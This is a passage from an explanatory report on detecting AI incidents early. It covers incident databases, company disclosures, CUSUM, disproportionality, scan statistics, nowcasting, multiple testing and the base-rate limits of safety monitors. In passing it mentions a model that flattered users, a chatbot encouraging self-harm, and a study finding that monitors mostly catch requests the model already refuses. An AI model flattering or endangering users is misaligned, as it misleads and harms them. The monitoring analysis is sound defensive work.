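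The March 2022 date also depends on very few cases. The database recorded roughly ten deepfake incidents in the fifteen months from October 2021 to December 2022, or about 0.7 a month. The model's baseline for a normal month came from a curve fitted to the whole period, including the surge. An analyst working in March 2022 could not have fitted that curve because the later data did not yet exist.

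Sparse data make it just as hard to tell whether a remedy worked. The study compares the three months before an August 2020 TikTok policy with the three months after, and credits the policy with a large drop in risk. But the database was then recording only about one deepfake incident every three to five months.

### Would experts do better?

The researchers propose that a panel of people who know the technology read the incident reports alongside the statistics and declare which phase a risk has reached, rather than leave that decision to software. They model this on the Covid-19 pandemic, when health agencies had to classify the pandemic's stage from case counts they knew were incomplete.

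They argue that someone will make such declarations anyway. In 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog said deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* ran a headline saying a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. A panel with a published method would at least have to explain how it reached its conclusion.

To show that expert reading can work, the researchers returned to self-driving cars. They excluded incidents outside California and those involving Teslas. They assumed that no company would knowingly make its cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents would depend mainly on how far the cars drove. They picked out three turning points from the remaining reports: a collision between a Waymo car and a bus in February 2016, a crash in June 2022 that showed Cruise was operating in the state, and the October 2023 accident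 that led to Cruise's withdrawal. They say they could identify two of the most important shifts in the official record from these events.

This is weak support for the proposal. The researchers did the reading themselves, in a paper that also analyses the official record, and they describe no precaution against letting that record influence them. The first turning point came before the official series began, so it could not be compared with that series. The official shifts nearest the other two came in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months from the dates the researchers chose. With five official shifts spread over about six years, a date picked at random would often fall as close to one.

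The assumption about safety is a bigger difficulty, because a software update can unintentionally make every car in a company's fleet worse at recognising cyclists. Early warning exists to catch that kind of change, but the method assumes it is rare. The researchers accept that they identified changes in where and how widely companies were operating, not in how dangerous the cars were.

Still, a person who reads the reports knows that Cruise has left the market, which the statistics couldn't show, and won't mistake the resulting headlines for a wave of new accidents. That is a good reason to have an informed person look at any apparent trend before announcing it. No one has tested whether a panel could judge the level of risk. A fair trial would give outside experts the database entries but not the collision reports, then compare their answers with those reports.

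### What companies tell their investors

Databases would depend less on journalists if companies published their own incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla looked for such disclosures in companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They matched 307 incidents in the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 companies listed on American stock exchanges, then searched each company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the 12 months after each incident.

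Only 4 of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, were identifiable in the filings. In three more cases, the company mentioned a lawsuit or investigation that followed but did not clearly describe the incident. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they contained nothing related.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. But investors can rarely learn much about what happened in an incident from this general language. Of the 278 incidents, only 84 had filings that mentioned both the type of technology involved and the type of harm.

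Money and lawsuits seem to explain most of the exceptions. Zillow, a property website, reported losing about $304 million on houses it bought with the help of a pricing algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million in costs from restructuring Cruise. By contrast, none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content was identifiable, nor was any of the 57 involving generative AI errors.

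The result doesn't mean that the companies broke the law. They have to tell investors about events that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's bad advice to one customer will rarely matter to the finances of Alphabet or Microsoft. No general American rule required them to report AI incidents during the study period. The sample is also narrow, because Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the incidents and the study left out private companies.

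The study also left out company blogs and press releases, where some of the fullest accounts appear. OpenAI's explanation of its flattering model and Anthropic's reports on its own tests would not have counted even if the study had listed both companies. The study therefore shows that voluntary disclosure is very rare in one channel, not that companies never disclose incidents. Companies that disclose incidents elsewhere choose which ones to describe and when.

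The AI Incident Database has sought information more directly by recording official responses from the companies that developed or used the systems involved, a practice borrowed from computer security. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which covers 962 incidents, reports that the database received very few responses. A company can respond without deciding that the incident matters to investors, so the lack of responses is harder to excuse than the gaps in the filings.

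Filings would be too slow for early warning in any case. Of the seven incidents that companies disclosed in some form, only three appeared within six months.

### Choosing the right use

The databases are most useful for learning what can go wrong. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database listed the case of an Australian patient whose doctor's AI note-taking software falsely recorded that she used psychedelic mushrooms. A clinic about to buy a similar product can start checking its notes for invented drug use before one of its own patients finds any. One well-documented case is enough to justify the check, even if the clinic doesn't know how common the error is.

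Classification makes such cases easier to find, but some labels are more dependable than others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small trial in which two experts and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. On severity, the experts agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of only 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on all five sets of categories, but only after the researchers rewrote the instructions for one set in response to the models' mistakes on those same ten incidents. The labels are good enough for finding similar cases, but a small change in average severity from one year to the next could easily result from inconsistent labelling.

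Companies can also test their early warning systems by recreating past incidents and checking whether the system would have raised an alarm. They should include less visible failures from their own records, since a system tested only on incidents that made the news may miss others.

Slow trends are useful if they are large and last for years. In the MIT tracker, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate images, video or voices now account for about half of all reported incidents (MIT AI Risk Initiative). A bank could reasonably respond by training its staff to recognise cloned voices. Shares are safer to rely on than totals because an increase in press coverage of AI doesn't by itself raise them, though they can still reflect what journalists find interesting. Trends can also reflect changes in method.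 The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and is still reclassifying its older entries, so a jump at that point may be due more to the new software than to any change in AI.

The AI Incident Database is far too slow to serve as a live alarm. One entry it added in September 2026 concerned a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate cameras to stalk his wife. Its source was a news story from October 2022, so faster editors could have added it years earlier. Another entry concerned a man who stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zurich in October 2024. Even faster editors could not have avoided that delay, because prosecutors' claim that he had used ChatGPT in his planning became news only as his trial approached, almost two years after the attack.

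The OECD's monitor is much quicker, since it runs every day and examines events from the previous four days. By the time an event appears there, the company at fault has often heard from a reporter. Other businesses that use the same product may not have heard anything, so a daily search of new entries could still give them a useful warning.

Neither collection can supply a rate of harm. Mengesha and colleagues use database entries only to set a minimum, because the true number of harms can't be lower than the number recorded. They combine this minimum with other evidence and make no estimate if the plausible range still spans more than a factor of 100.

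A usable incident rate would require a report of every event of a defined kind and a measure of exposure, both of which California already collects for self-driving cars. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a presentation for a US government workshop, suggests a mandatory federal repository that would receive first-hand reports and allow officials to investigate them. Chatbot providers would also have to publish how many conversations they handle, as a measure of exposure.

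## How can software tell a new problem from ordinary variation?

When complaints about Claude Code began in March 2026, Anthropic struggled at first to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Public health agencies have a similar problem with disease reports, which rise and fall for many reasons besides outbreaks, and statisticians have spent decades developing methods to handle it. Nearly all the evidence on how well these methods work comes from disease and drug surveillance, and this section applies it to AI by analogy. The complaint figures for AI products in the examples below are invented.

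### Setting a baseline

A baseline is the number of complaints a company should expect if nothing new has gone wrong. It should vary by day and hour, because people's use of the product does. A coding tool that people use mostly at work might get 25 complaints on a typical Tuesday and 8 on a typical Sunday, so 18 on a Sunday is more surprising than 30 on a Tuesday. Each product version also needs its own baseline. People often complain about any change, so a company should compare a new version's first week with the first week of earlier versions.

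Adjusting for volume of use is often the most important correction. The software should multiply the usual complaint rate by the number of conversations that day and compare the result with the actual count. If a chatbot usually draws 20 complaints per million conversations, about 30 complaints on a day with 1.5 million conversations are no sign of new harm. For an agent, a company might count tasks or commands instead of conversations, because an agent that spends an hour running commands has far more chances to delete a file than a chatbot that answers one question.

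Sometimes nobody has recorded the exposure. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, describe a 2011 rise in German reports of campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. A dangerous strain of E. coli was spreading at the time, so doctors were testing more patients with stomach illness and probably found more campylobacter even though it hadn't become more common. Germany recorded positive tests but not the total number of tests, so statisticians couldn't adjust for the extra testing. An AI provider would have the same problem if it doubled the number of conversations it screened but recorded only those it flagged.

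The design of a feedback form can change the share of messages that report a fault. *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines a year of feedback, about 50 million messages, on six services of the Chinese app WeChat. In the main messaging service, 67% of the messages reported a fault, compared with 11% in the workplace version. The researchers think one reason is that the messaging service made users choose a category of problem before they could write anything, which put off people who only wanted to chat or make a suggestion. A company that redesigns its form should therefore expect its baseline to change on the day the new form launches.

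The remaining choice is how much history to use. One method in American disease surveillance compares each day or week with the previous seven. It needs little data, but an outbreak soon becomes part of its own baseline. When Salmon and colleagues applied this method to German salmonella reports from 2011, an outbreak linked to bean sprouts pushed the alarm limit so high that a smaller outbreak straight afterwards would have gone undetected. The method they recommend uses several years of data, leaves out the most recent 26 weeks, and gives less weight to past outbreaks. This method is less suited to chatbots than to salmonella, because a chatbot may go through several versions in 26 weeks.

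Very short baselines are also unreliable because the past count is itself partly due to chance. In *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005) tried using each New York postal district's count from seven days earlier as the expected count for today. Software that treated those counts as exact found at least one "statistically significant" outbreak on each of 365 days.

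### Cumulative sums

The simplest alarm compares each day's count with a fixed limit, often three standard deviations above the baseline. If complaints arrive independently at an average of 20 a day, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average, or about 4.47. The limit is then 20 + 3 × 4.47 = 33.4. This rule catches a large jump on the day it happens, but it can miss a moderate rise that persists because it checks each day separately.

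A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, instead keeps a running total of the excess. Suppose the company wants to catch a rise from 20 complaints a day to 30. Each day, it subtracts 24.66 from the number of complaints and adds the result to the total. If the total would fall below zero, the company sets it to zero. If the total passes a threshold, here 20, the company raises an alert.

| Day | Complaints | Count minus 24.66 | Running total | Above 33.4? |
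|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 6.34 | 6.34 | No |
| 2 | 29 | 4.34 | 10.68 | No |
| 3 | 33 | 8.34 | 19.02 | No |
| 4 | 30 | 5.34 | 24.36 (alert) | No |

No single day is far enough from the average to trigger the three-standard-deviation rule, but four such days in a row are very unlikely if the average is 20.

The figure 24.66 is the break-even point between the two averages. For a count of *x*, the logarithm of how much likelier that count is at the higher average λ₁ than at the usual average λ₀ is *x* ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀). Setting this to zero gives the reference value, which *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts* calls *k*:

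k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀) = 10 / ln 1.5 = 24.66

A day with 25 or more complaints is evidence that the average has risen to 30, and a day with fewer is evidence that it is still 20. The running total can't fall below zero, because otherwise a spring with few complaints would build up a large negative total that could hide a bad week in summer.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that the average time to a false alarm is at least *e*ʰ, where *h* is the threshold measured in logarithms of likelihood. In this example each complaint counts as ln 1.5 on that scale, so a threshold of 20 complaints guarantees an average of at least 1.5²⁰ days, or about nine years, between the start of monitoring and a false alarm. A threshold of 10 would have caught the rise on day two instead of day four, but it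 guarantees an average of only about 58 days.

Caution is cheaper than this suggests. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) reports that, for any given limit on false alarms, no other rule has a shorter average delay in the worst case, provided the distributions before and after the change are known. It also gives an approximate delay, which for Poisson counts is

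delay ≈ ln(average time to a false alarm) / [λ₁ ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)]

For a rise from 20 to 30, the denominator is 2.16, so making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only about one day. Small changes take much longer to detect. With the same nine-year guarantee, detecting a rise from 20 to 24 would take about 22 days instead of four.

The three-standard-deviation rule performs better than it appears to in the table. When complaints average 30 a day, about one day in four has 34 or more, which is enough to trigger an alarm. The rule would therefore usually fire within four days, though about three times in ten it would take longer. Its larger disadvantage here is about one false alarm a year.

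All these figures assume that complaints arrive independently, which they rarely do. One angry customer may write six times, and a short outage can bring in hundreds of messages in an hour. Statisticians call the extra variation overdispersion, and a company that ignores it will get more false alarms than the formulas predict. Salmon and colleagues account for this variation by replacing the Poisson distribution with one whose variance can exceed its average.

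The method also works when the baseline changes from day to day. *Approaches to Syndromic Surveillance When Data Consist of Small Regional Counts* (Rogerson and Yamada) calculates a new reference value for each day and rescales the excess so that busy and quiet days contribute fairly. If the chatbot has 1.5 million conversations one day, the expected count is 30, the worrying level is 45 and the reference value becomes 37.0. The method works well when the expected counts are accurate. In simulations with different seasons, weekday patterns and amounts of random noise, *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) found that a CUSUM of a model's prediction errors did significantly better than the American short-baseline methods in every scenario.

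A CUSUM is unreliable when the expected counts are poorly modeled. Rogerson and Yamada tested the method on respiratory infections in 287 Boston districts over 303 days. They set the thresholds to give only a 5% chance of any false alarm across all the districts in that period, but alarms went off in 58 districts. Infections across the area had risen by about 10% from the earlier years, to 36.8 a day, and the small excesses accumulated in one district after another. The rise may have been real, but Rogerson and Yamada warn that a CUSUM also climbs when the expected counts are wrong. Unkel, Farrington and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical methods for the prospective detection of infectious disease outbreaks*, add that a method sensitive to small, lasting changes in illness is equally sensitive to such changes in how people report it.

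### Finding when behaviour changed

A CUSUM is a form of change-point detection, a way of finding when a series of numbers began to follow a different pattern. The last day the running total was zero is a rough estimate of when the rise began, which can help engineers find the cause. If an update went out the next morning, for example, they know to check it first. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the data, as the shifting dates for the surge in deepfake incidents showed.

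Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that companies should apply change-point detection to language models in use. A company would score each completed interaction for some property, such as whether the model refused or whether its answer agreed with a reliable source, and watch for a lasting shift in the scores instead of waiting for complaints. An alarm could lead to human review or the suspension of a feature. Xie points out that thresholds that assume interactions are independent may be wrong, because users adapt to earlier answers and later parts of a conversation depend on earlier ones. The article does not test the approach.

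Scores from real conversations also change when users do. If students return in September and ask for more help with essays, the refusal rate may shift even though the model is the same. A company can separate changes in the model from changes in its users by asking the model the same questions every day. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes storing the distribution of a model's responses as a baseline and measuring how far later responses have moved from it. One of its suggested measures, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the share of each type of response. Suppose a model used to refuse a borderline medical question 10% of the time, answer with a warning 30% and answer without one 60%. If the shares are now 4%, 16% and 80%, the total variation is (6 + 14 + 20) / 2, or 20 percentage points.

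The company also has to choose what to compare new results with. A model that drifts by one point a week will look almost unchanged from the previous week, but after 20 weeks it could be 20 points from where it started. Comparing with a fixed starting point is better for catching this kind of slow decline, while comparing with last week is better for catching a sudden fault after an update. A company needs both comparisons and can run both on the same data.

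A large provider handles so many conversations that nearly any difference between two samples will be statistically significant. If a behaviour appears in 0.50% of ten million conversations one day and 0.51% the next, chance alone would rarely explain the gap, but it may not be worth investigating. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring techniques, distinguishes tests of whether two samples differ from measures of how much they differ. An alert should depend on both the test result and the size of the difference.

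### Disproportionality

Drug regulators often receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took the drug. They therefore check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug, a method called disproportionality analysis. A company can use the same method on complaints.

Suppose a company has 2,000 complaints about a new version of its chatbot, and 60 of them mention flattery. It has 18,000 complaints about other versions, of which 90 mention flattery. The proportional reporting ratio is the first share divided by the second:

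(60 / 2,000) / (90 / 18,000) = 3% / 0.5% = 6

Flattery is six times as prominent among complaints about the new version. *Adverse event profile of five anti head and neck squamous cell carcinoma drugs*, a study of cancer treatments, counts a result as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how hard the difference is to explain by chance. The flattery complaints pass easily, with a chi-squared of about 151.

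That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the new version flatters people more. The ratio depends on flattery's share of all complaints, so it can rise because other complaints fell. Suppose the new version has had two million conversations and the older ones three million. Users then complain about flattery 30 times per million conversations in both. The ratio is 6 only because total complaints have dropped from 6,000 per million to 1,000, perhaps because the new version crashes less. Publicity can also raise the ratio, if a newspaper calls the new version a flatterer and users adopt the word for complaints they would otherwise have described differently.

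*Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* says that disproportionality analyses can suggest hypotheses but cannot measure risk or establish cause, because the reports don't show how many people were exposed. Researchers often forget these limits. In *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) describe a surge of published analyses, helped by free public databases. They say that misread results have caused unjustified alarm and obscured real signals.

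A provider knows how many conversations each version has had, so it should also calculate the rate per conversation and trust that more. Disproportionality is more useful to outsiders, such as a regulator that has complaints but no usage figures. It also depends on the quality of the reports. In the WEB-RADR project, methods of this kind did no better than chance on social media posts.

### Problems confined to one group

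A fault may affect only Portuguese speakers, or only people whose requests go to one data centre, and so barely change the overall count. A company could check every group separately, but it wouldn't know in advance which groups to form or how many days of data to combine.

A scan statistic checks many combinations of area and time period and picks the most unusual. Kulldorff and colleagues developed a version for New York City's health department that uses visits to emergency departments. Their software draws circles with a radius of up to five kilometres around points on the map, and checks each circle over periods ranging from the last day to the last seven days. The software calculates the expected number of visits from the visit data itself. If a district normally has 2% of the city's diarrhoea cases and the city has 300 today, the district should have about six.

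Each combination of area and period then gets a score:

(c/μ)ᶜ × [(C − c) / (C − μ)]ᶜ⁻ᶜ′, where the last exponent is C − c

Here *c* is the number of cases inside the area and period, μ is the number expected there, and *C* is the total in the whole dataset. The score is large when cases are concentrated in that area and period.

With so many combinations, the highest score will always look impressive. To test whether it could be due to chance, the software shuffles the dates among the cases 999 times, which breaks any real link between time and place, and records the highest score from each shuffled dataset. If the highest score from the real data exceeds all but a few of these, chance is an unlikely explanation. This corrects for searching many overlapping areas on one day, but not for repeating the search every day.

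Kulldorff and colleagues replayed a year of hospital visits for diarrhoea as if each day were the present, running one analysis by home address and another by hospital. The strongest signal by home address came on 9 February 2002, when 17 districts in the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan had 63 cases in two days instead of the expected 34.7. A citywide outbreak, probably of rotavirus, began the next day. Eight signals passed a threshold at which the researchers expected about two by chance. They consider at most two of the eight to be false alarms because they assume that every signal close to a citywide outbreak was connected with it. This assumption is generous, since the outbreaks lasted for weeks and some chance signals would have fallen near one anyway.

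New York City's health department has run the method every day on emergency department visits since November 2003. Since 2014 it has also run it on infectious disease reports from doctors and laboratories. *Daily Reportable Disease Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection, New York City, New York, USA* (Greene, Peterson and colleagues, 2016) describes daily searches covering 35 of these diseases. According to *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan*, these searches gave the first signal of a 2015 outbreak of legionellosis, a severe lung infection, that was the second largest of its kind in the United States.

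An AI company could replace districts with combinations of language, country, product version and server type. It would have to decide which combinations count as neighbours, because software has no equivalent of the map used for diseases. The method also can't detect a fault that strikes every group equally, because each group's share stays the same, so it has to run alongside an ordinary count of the total. It is also very sensitive to missing data. In New York, the first trials produced several highly significant "outbreaks" that were caused by hospitals sending incomplete records. A provider whose classifier was switched off in one region for a week would get similar false alarms.

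### Reports that have not arrived yet

Because of reporting delays, the counts are least complete for the most recent days, which matter most for early warning. If the company sorts complaints by the day of the failure, a chart will nearly always show an apparent improvement over the last few days.

Epidemiologists correct for this with nowcasting, which estimates how many events have already happened but not yet reached the database. In the simplest version, a company finds from past failures that 40% of complaints arrive within a day of the failure. If it has received 24 complaints about yesterday's failures, it estimates an eventual total of 24 / 0.4, or 60. A proper nowcast also gives a range, since the early count could easily have been 18 or 30 by chance.

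The method assumes that people report as quickly as they used to, which may be wrong when an accurate estimate matters most. *A modelling approach for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance data* notes that delays can shorten during an epidemic because doctors and patients are more alert, or lengthen because clinics are overwhelmed. If a news story prompts users to complain sooner, so that 60% of complaints now arrive within a day, the true total in the example is 40 and the estimate of 60 is 50% too high. Recording the dates of both the failure and the complaint lets the company notice that the delay has changed. Weekends need their own correction because health systems record very few cases on Saturdays and Sundays, according to *Nowcast-It*, a set of nowcasting tools.

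### Problems that have no name yet

The methods so far require somebody to have decided what to count. Before April 2025 OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and a company in that position may have no complaint category for it either. Software can instead group complaints with similar meanings, much as Clio does with conversations, and compare the size of each group with its own baseline. To compare one week with the next, the company has to keep the groups fixed and put complaints that fit none of them in a separate pile. Sudden growth in that pile is also a signal.

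Investigating the biggest groups of messages first can miss severe faults. Jiang and colleagues studied 509 WeChat faults that engineers had confirmed and linked to users' messages. More severe faults generally attracted more messages, but one fault in the second most severe of five classes drew only 15 all year, while one in the least severe class drew 10,500. The tone of a message was little help in identifying severe faults except in WeChat's games, and its length was also a poor guide.

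A group of only 15 messages can stand out if its baseline is close to zero and the messages arrive together, so growth is a better guide than size. For the worst harms, waiting for growth is too slow. Rogerson and Yamada remark that a single case involving certain biological agents is enough for an alert, without sophisticated statistics. A message saying that a chatbot encouraged a child to hurt themselves should go straight to a person, however many such messages usually arrive.

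### Watching thousands of categories

A company that splits its complaints by topic, language, country and version will soon have thousands of counts to watch. If it watches 5,000, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, it should expect 50 false alarms a day even when nothing is wrong. The counts can far outnumber the reports. According to Salmon and colleagues, the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, received just over 1,000 disease reports a day but searched about half a million series of counts for anything unusual.

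The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 5,000 counts to 5%, each count must have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering one. Rogerson and Yamada used this correction in Boston, treating 287 districts over 303 days as 86,961 tests. They had to set each district's threshold high enough that its false alarms would average 1.7 million days apart.

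A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false. The usual procedure, published by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg in 1995, ranks the results from most to least surprising. With 5,000 counts and a target of 10%, the most surprising result must have a probability of at most 0.00002 of arising by chance, the second 0.00004, the tenth 0.0002, and so on. The company finds the last result on the list that meets the limit for its rank, then investigates that result and everything above it. Several moderately surprising results can therefore qualify together even if none would qualify alone.

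This needs the whole list, so it suits a morning review better than a continuous alarm. *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control* (2020) deals with decisions that must be made as each number arrives, before later ones are known. Every correction still depends on sound baselines. If the company forgets to account for a public holiday, hundreds of counts may be wrong in the same direction, and no adjustment for chance will help.

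For common complaints, reducing false alarms adds only a modest delay. Suppose software tracks 5,000 categories that each average 20 complaints a day, with the CUSUM threshold of 20 from earlier. Nine years between false alarms in each category allows up to 1.5 a day across all 5,000. Raising the threshold to about 29 would cut that to one a month at most, and the delay in catching a rise to 30 complaints a day would grow from about four days to five and a half.

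Increases in rare complaints take much longer to detect. If a category averages one complaint every ten days and the rate rises by half, the same formula gives a delay of roughly three years. Merging related categories helps, and so does dropping categories that nobody would act on.

### Combining logs, reports and posts

Each source can make up for some of what the others miss, but there is no standard method for combining them. *Methodological challenges to multivariate syndromic surveillance*, a case study of Swiss animal health data, concludes that the best method depends on the problem, including whether the data are of the same type and equally detailed. Logs, reports and posts differ in both type and detail. A provider can calculate a rate from its logs, but it can rarely say how many people might have posted about a failure and didn't, so adding the three counts together would be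 a mistake. It makes more sense to keep a separate baseline for each source and combine the strength of the evidence.

Suppose a new fault makes a rise in flagged conversations five times as likely, a rise in user reports four times as likely, and a rise in public posts three times as likely. If all three rise and the sources are independent, the company can multiply these figures, and the combined evidence favours a fault by 60 to 1.

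One viral story can make all three rise at once. Suppose thousands of people repost a screenshot of a chatbot praising a dangerous diet. Some complain to the company about the screenshot or about their own conversations from weeks ago. Others type the same question into the chatbot to see what happens, so the classifiers flag many more conversations. All of this could happen even if the chatbot's behavior hadn't changed, so multiplying to get 60 would count one piece of evidence three times.

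The company can sort out much of this by tracing each item to the event behind it. Staff should count all reposts of the screenshot as one item. They should date each complaint by when the conversation took place, not when the complaint was made, and can use a session identifier to check the date. They should also count conversations that copy the question from the screenshot separately. The remaining items are closer to independent evidence, and the fixed set of daily questions provides a further check that publicity cannot affect.

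A story may be true and important even if it doesn't count as confirmation. The people who complain about old conversations may have been harmed weeks ago without knowing that anyone else was. The company can best use the screenshot by searching its logs from before Monday for the same behaviour, because nobody was imitating the story then.

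## Why are most alerts false when incidents are rare?

If a new fault begins on only one day in a thousand, evidence that is 60 times more likely if there is a fault than if there isn't makes a fault only about 6% likely. Rarer incidents need stronger evidence, and the most dangerous uses of a chatbot are much rarer than one in a thousand.

### Working out precision

The precision of an alarm depends on the base rate *b*, the sensitivity *s* and the false-positive rate *f*. Of all the cases examined, a share *sb* are real incidents that the system flags, and a share *f*(1 − *b*) are harmless cases that it flags. Dividing the real alerts by all the alerts gives a form of Bayes' rule:

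precision = *sb* / [*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

In an invented example, a provider's users have 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A detector with 95% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 95 of the dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 0.095%, so about one alert in 1,000 is real.

In a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless conversations, 99.9% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens text for harm, therefore also calculates precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes a similar point about F1, a popular score that combines precision with sensitivity. Test designers make misuse far more common than it is in real traffic, so a high F1 is weak evidence of how well a monitor will perform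 in deployment.

A test with no false alarms can also mislead. To be cautious, *SITO* uses the upper end of the plausible range for the false-positive rate. If a detector wrongly flags none of 1,000 harmless messages, that upper end is about 0.38%, which would still allow 380,000 false alerts a day in the example. A provider would need to test about 3,800 harmless messages without an error to show that the rate was below 0.1%.

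The harmless messages used to set a monitor's alert threshold have to resemble the provider's own traffic, or the false alarm rate may differ from the intended one. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of one collection of harmless chat messages and found that the same settings flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another.

### Adding a second check

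If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, the provider in the example would need about 1,100 full-time reviewers. A slower, more accurate classifier could filter the alerts first. If it has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, about 86 real alerts and 1,000 false ones would remain. Precision would rise to about 8%, and 12 reviewers could check the remaining alerts. However, the system would miss nine or ten more incidents, for a total of about 14.

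The search for scheming on X also worked in stages, narrowing 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents. For threats to other people, OpenAI uses automated detection followed by review by a small human team. Even a small share of a large company's traffic can overwhelm such a team, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a team that could not keep up.

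The 8% figure assumes that the two checks err independently. This assumption has little effect on the number of dangerous conversations caught. The second check would catch 90 of the 100 if it examined all of them, so the pair must catch between 85 and 90, however their errors overlap. The assumption matters much more for false alarms. The second check would also flag a million harmless conversations if it examined them all, and those could include anywhere from none to all of the 100,000 that the first check flagged.

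Two classifiers can make the same errors. If the first mistakes a crime novelist's murder scene for a murder plan, a second one reading the same words may well do the same. If the second classifier wrongly flagged 30% of the first one's false alarms instead of 1%, about 30,000 false alerts would remain, and precision would be under 0.3%.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found that monitors caught more of the harmful requests that the model refused than of those it answered, even though users most needed the monitors when the model answered.

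A provider can reduce the overlap between the two checks' false positives by giving the second check different information, such as the account's history. It should also measure the second check's false-positive rate on conversations that the first check wrongly flagged. A rate measured on ordinary conversations will be far too low, because most of them are about harmless topics such as recipes or spreadsheets.

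### Axelsson's argument

Computer security specialists faced this problem long before chatbots, when they built intrusion detection systems to search a network's records for signs of an attack. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that these systems are limited mainly by how well they suppress false alarms, not by how well they recognise attacks. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging evidence without considering how rare the event is.

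A hypothetical small network produces a million records a day. An average intrusion affects about ten records, so grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions.

| False-alarm rate | Share of intrusions detected | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 66% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | About 2% |

Missing nearly a third of intrusions lowers precision by only eight percentage points, while a hundredfold increase in the false-alarm rate brings it close to zero. Axelsson compared published test results with his target false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and found that several systems had rates 10 to 1,000 times higher. A few came close to the target, mostly by looking for known attack patterns, but he doubted that those results would hold on real networks.

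The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that a 2% precision is useless. One security officer could probably check 102 alerts a day if each took a minute or two. Axelsson acknowledged that staff might have time to investigate every alert, but believed that with so many false ones they would learn to ignore the alarm. He noted that nobody had tested this in computer security.

His base rate was also an assumption, as he said. The problem is harder for an AI provider looking for one dangerous conversation in a million, which is 20 times rarer than he assumed, and easier for a provider looking for something more common than he assumed.

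### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can measure precision more easily than AI companies can because they eventually learn which patients became ill. Epic Systems, whose records software is common in American hospitals, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives.

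*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The following table uses the paper's totals.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

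The model raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis (its precision). It caught 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Of the 843 patients with sepsis it caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so an alert could add little for most of the others.

The Epic model's alerts were mostly false because it was a weak detector. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of stays, and an alert raised the probability only to 12%. Rarity explains little of this failure, since the detector in the chatbot example would have had a precision above 98% at the same base rate. A company with a poor classifier can do the same calculation before attributing its false alerts to the base rate.

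The number of patients staff had to examine for each case of sepsis depended on how they used the alerts. If they responded only to a patient's first alert, they would have examined eight, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. If they re-examined patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, the number would have been 109, according to Healthcare Innovation.

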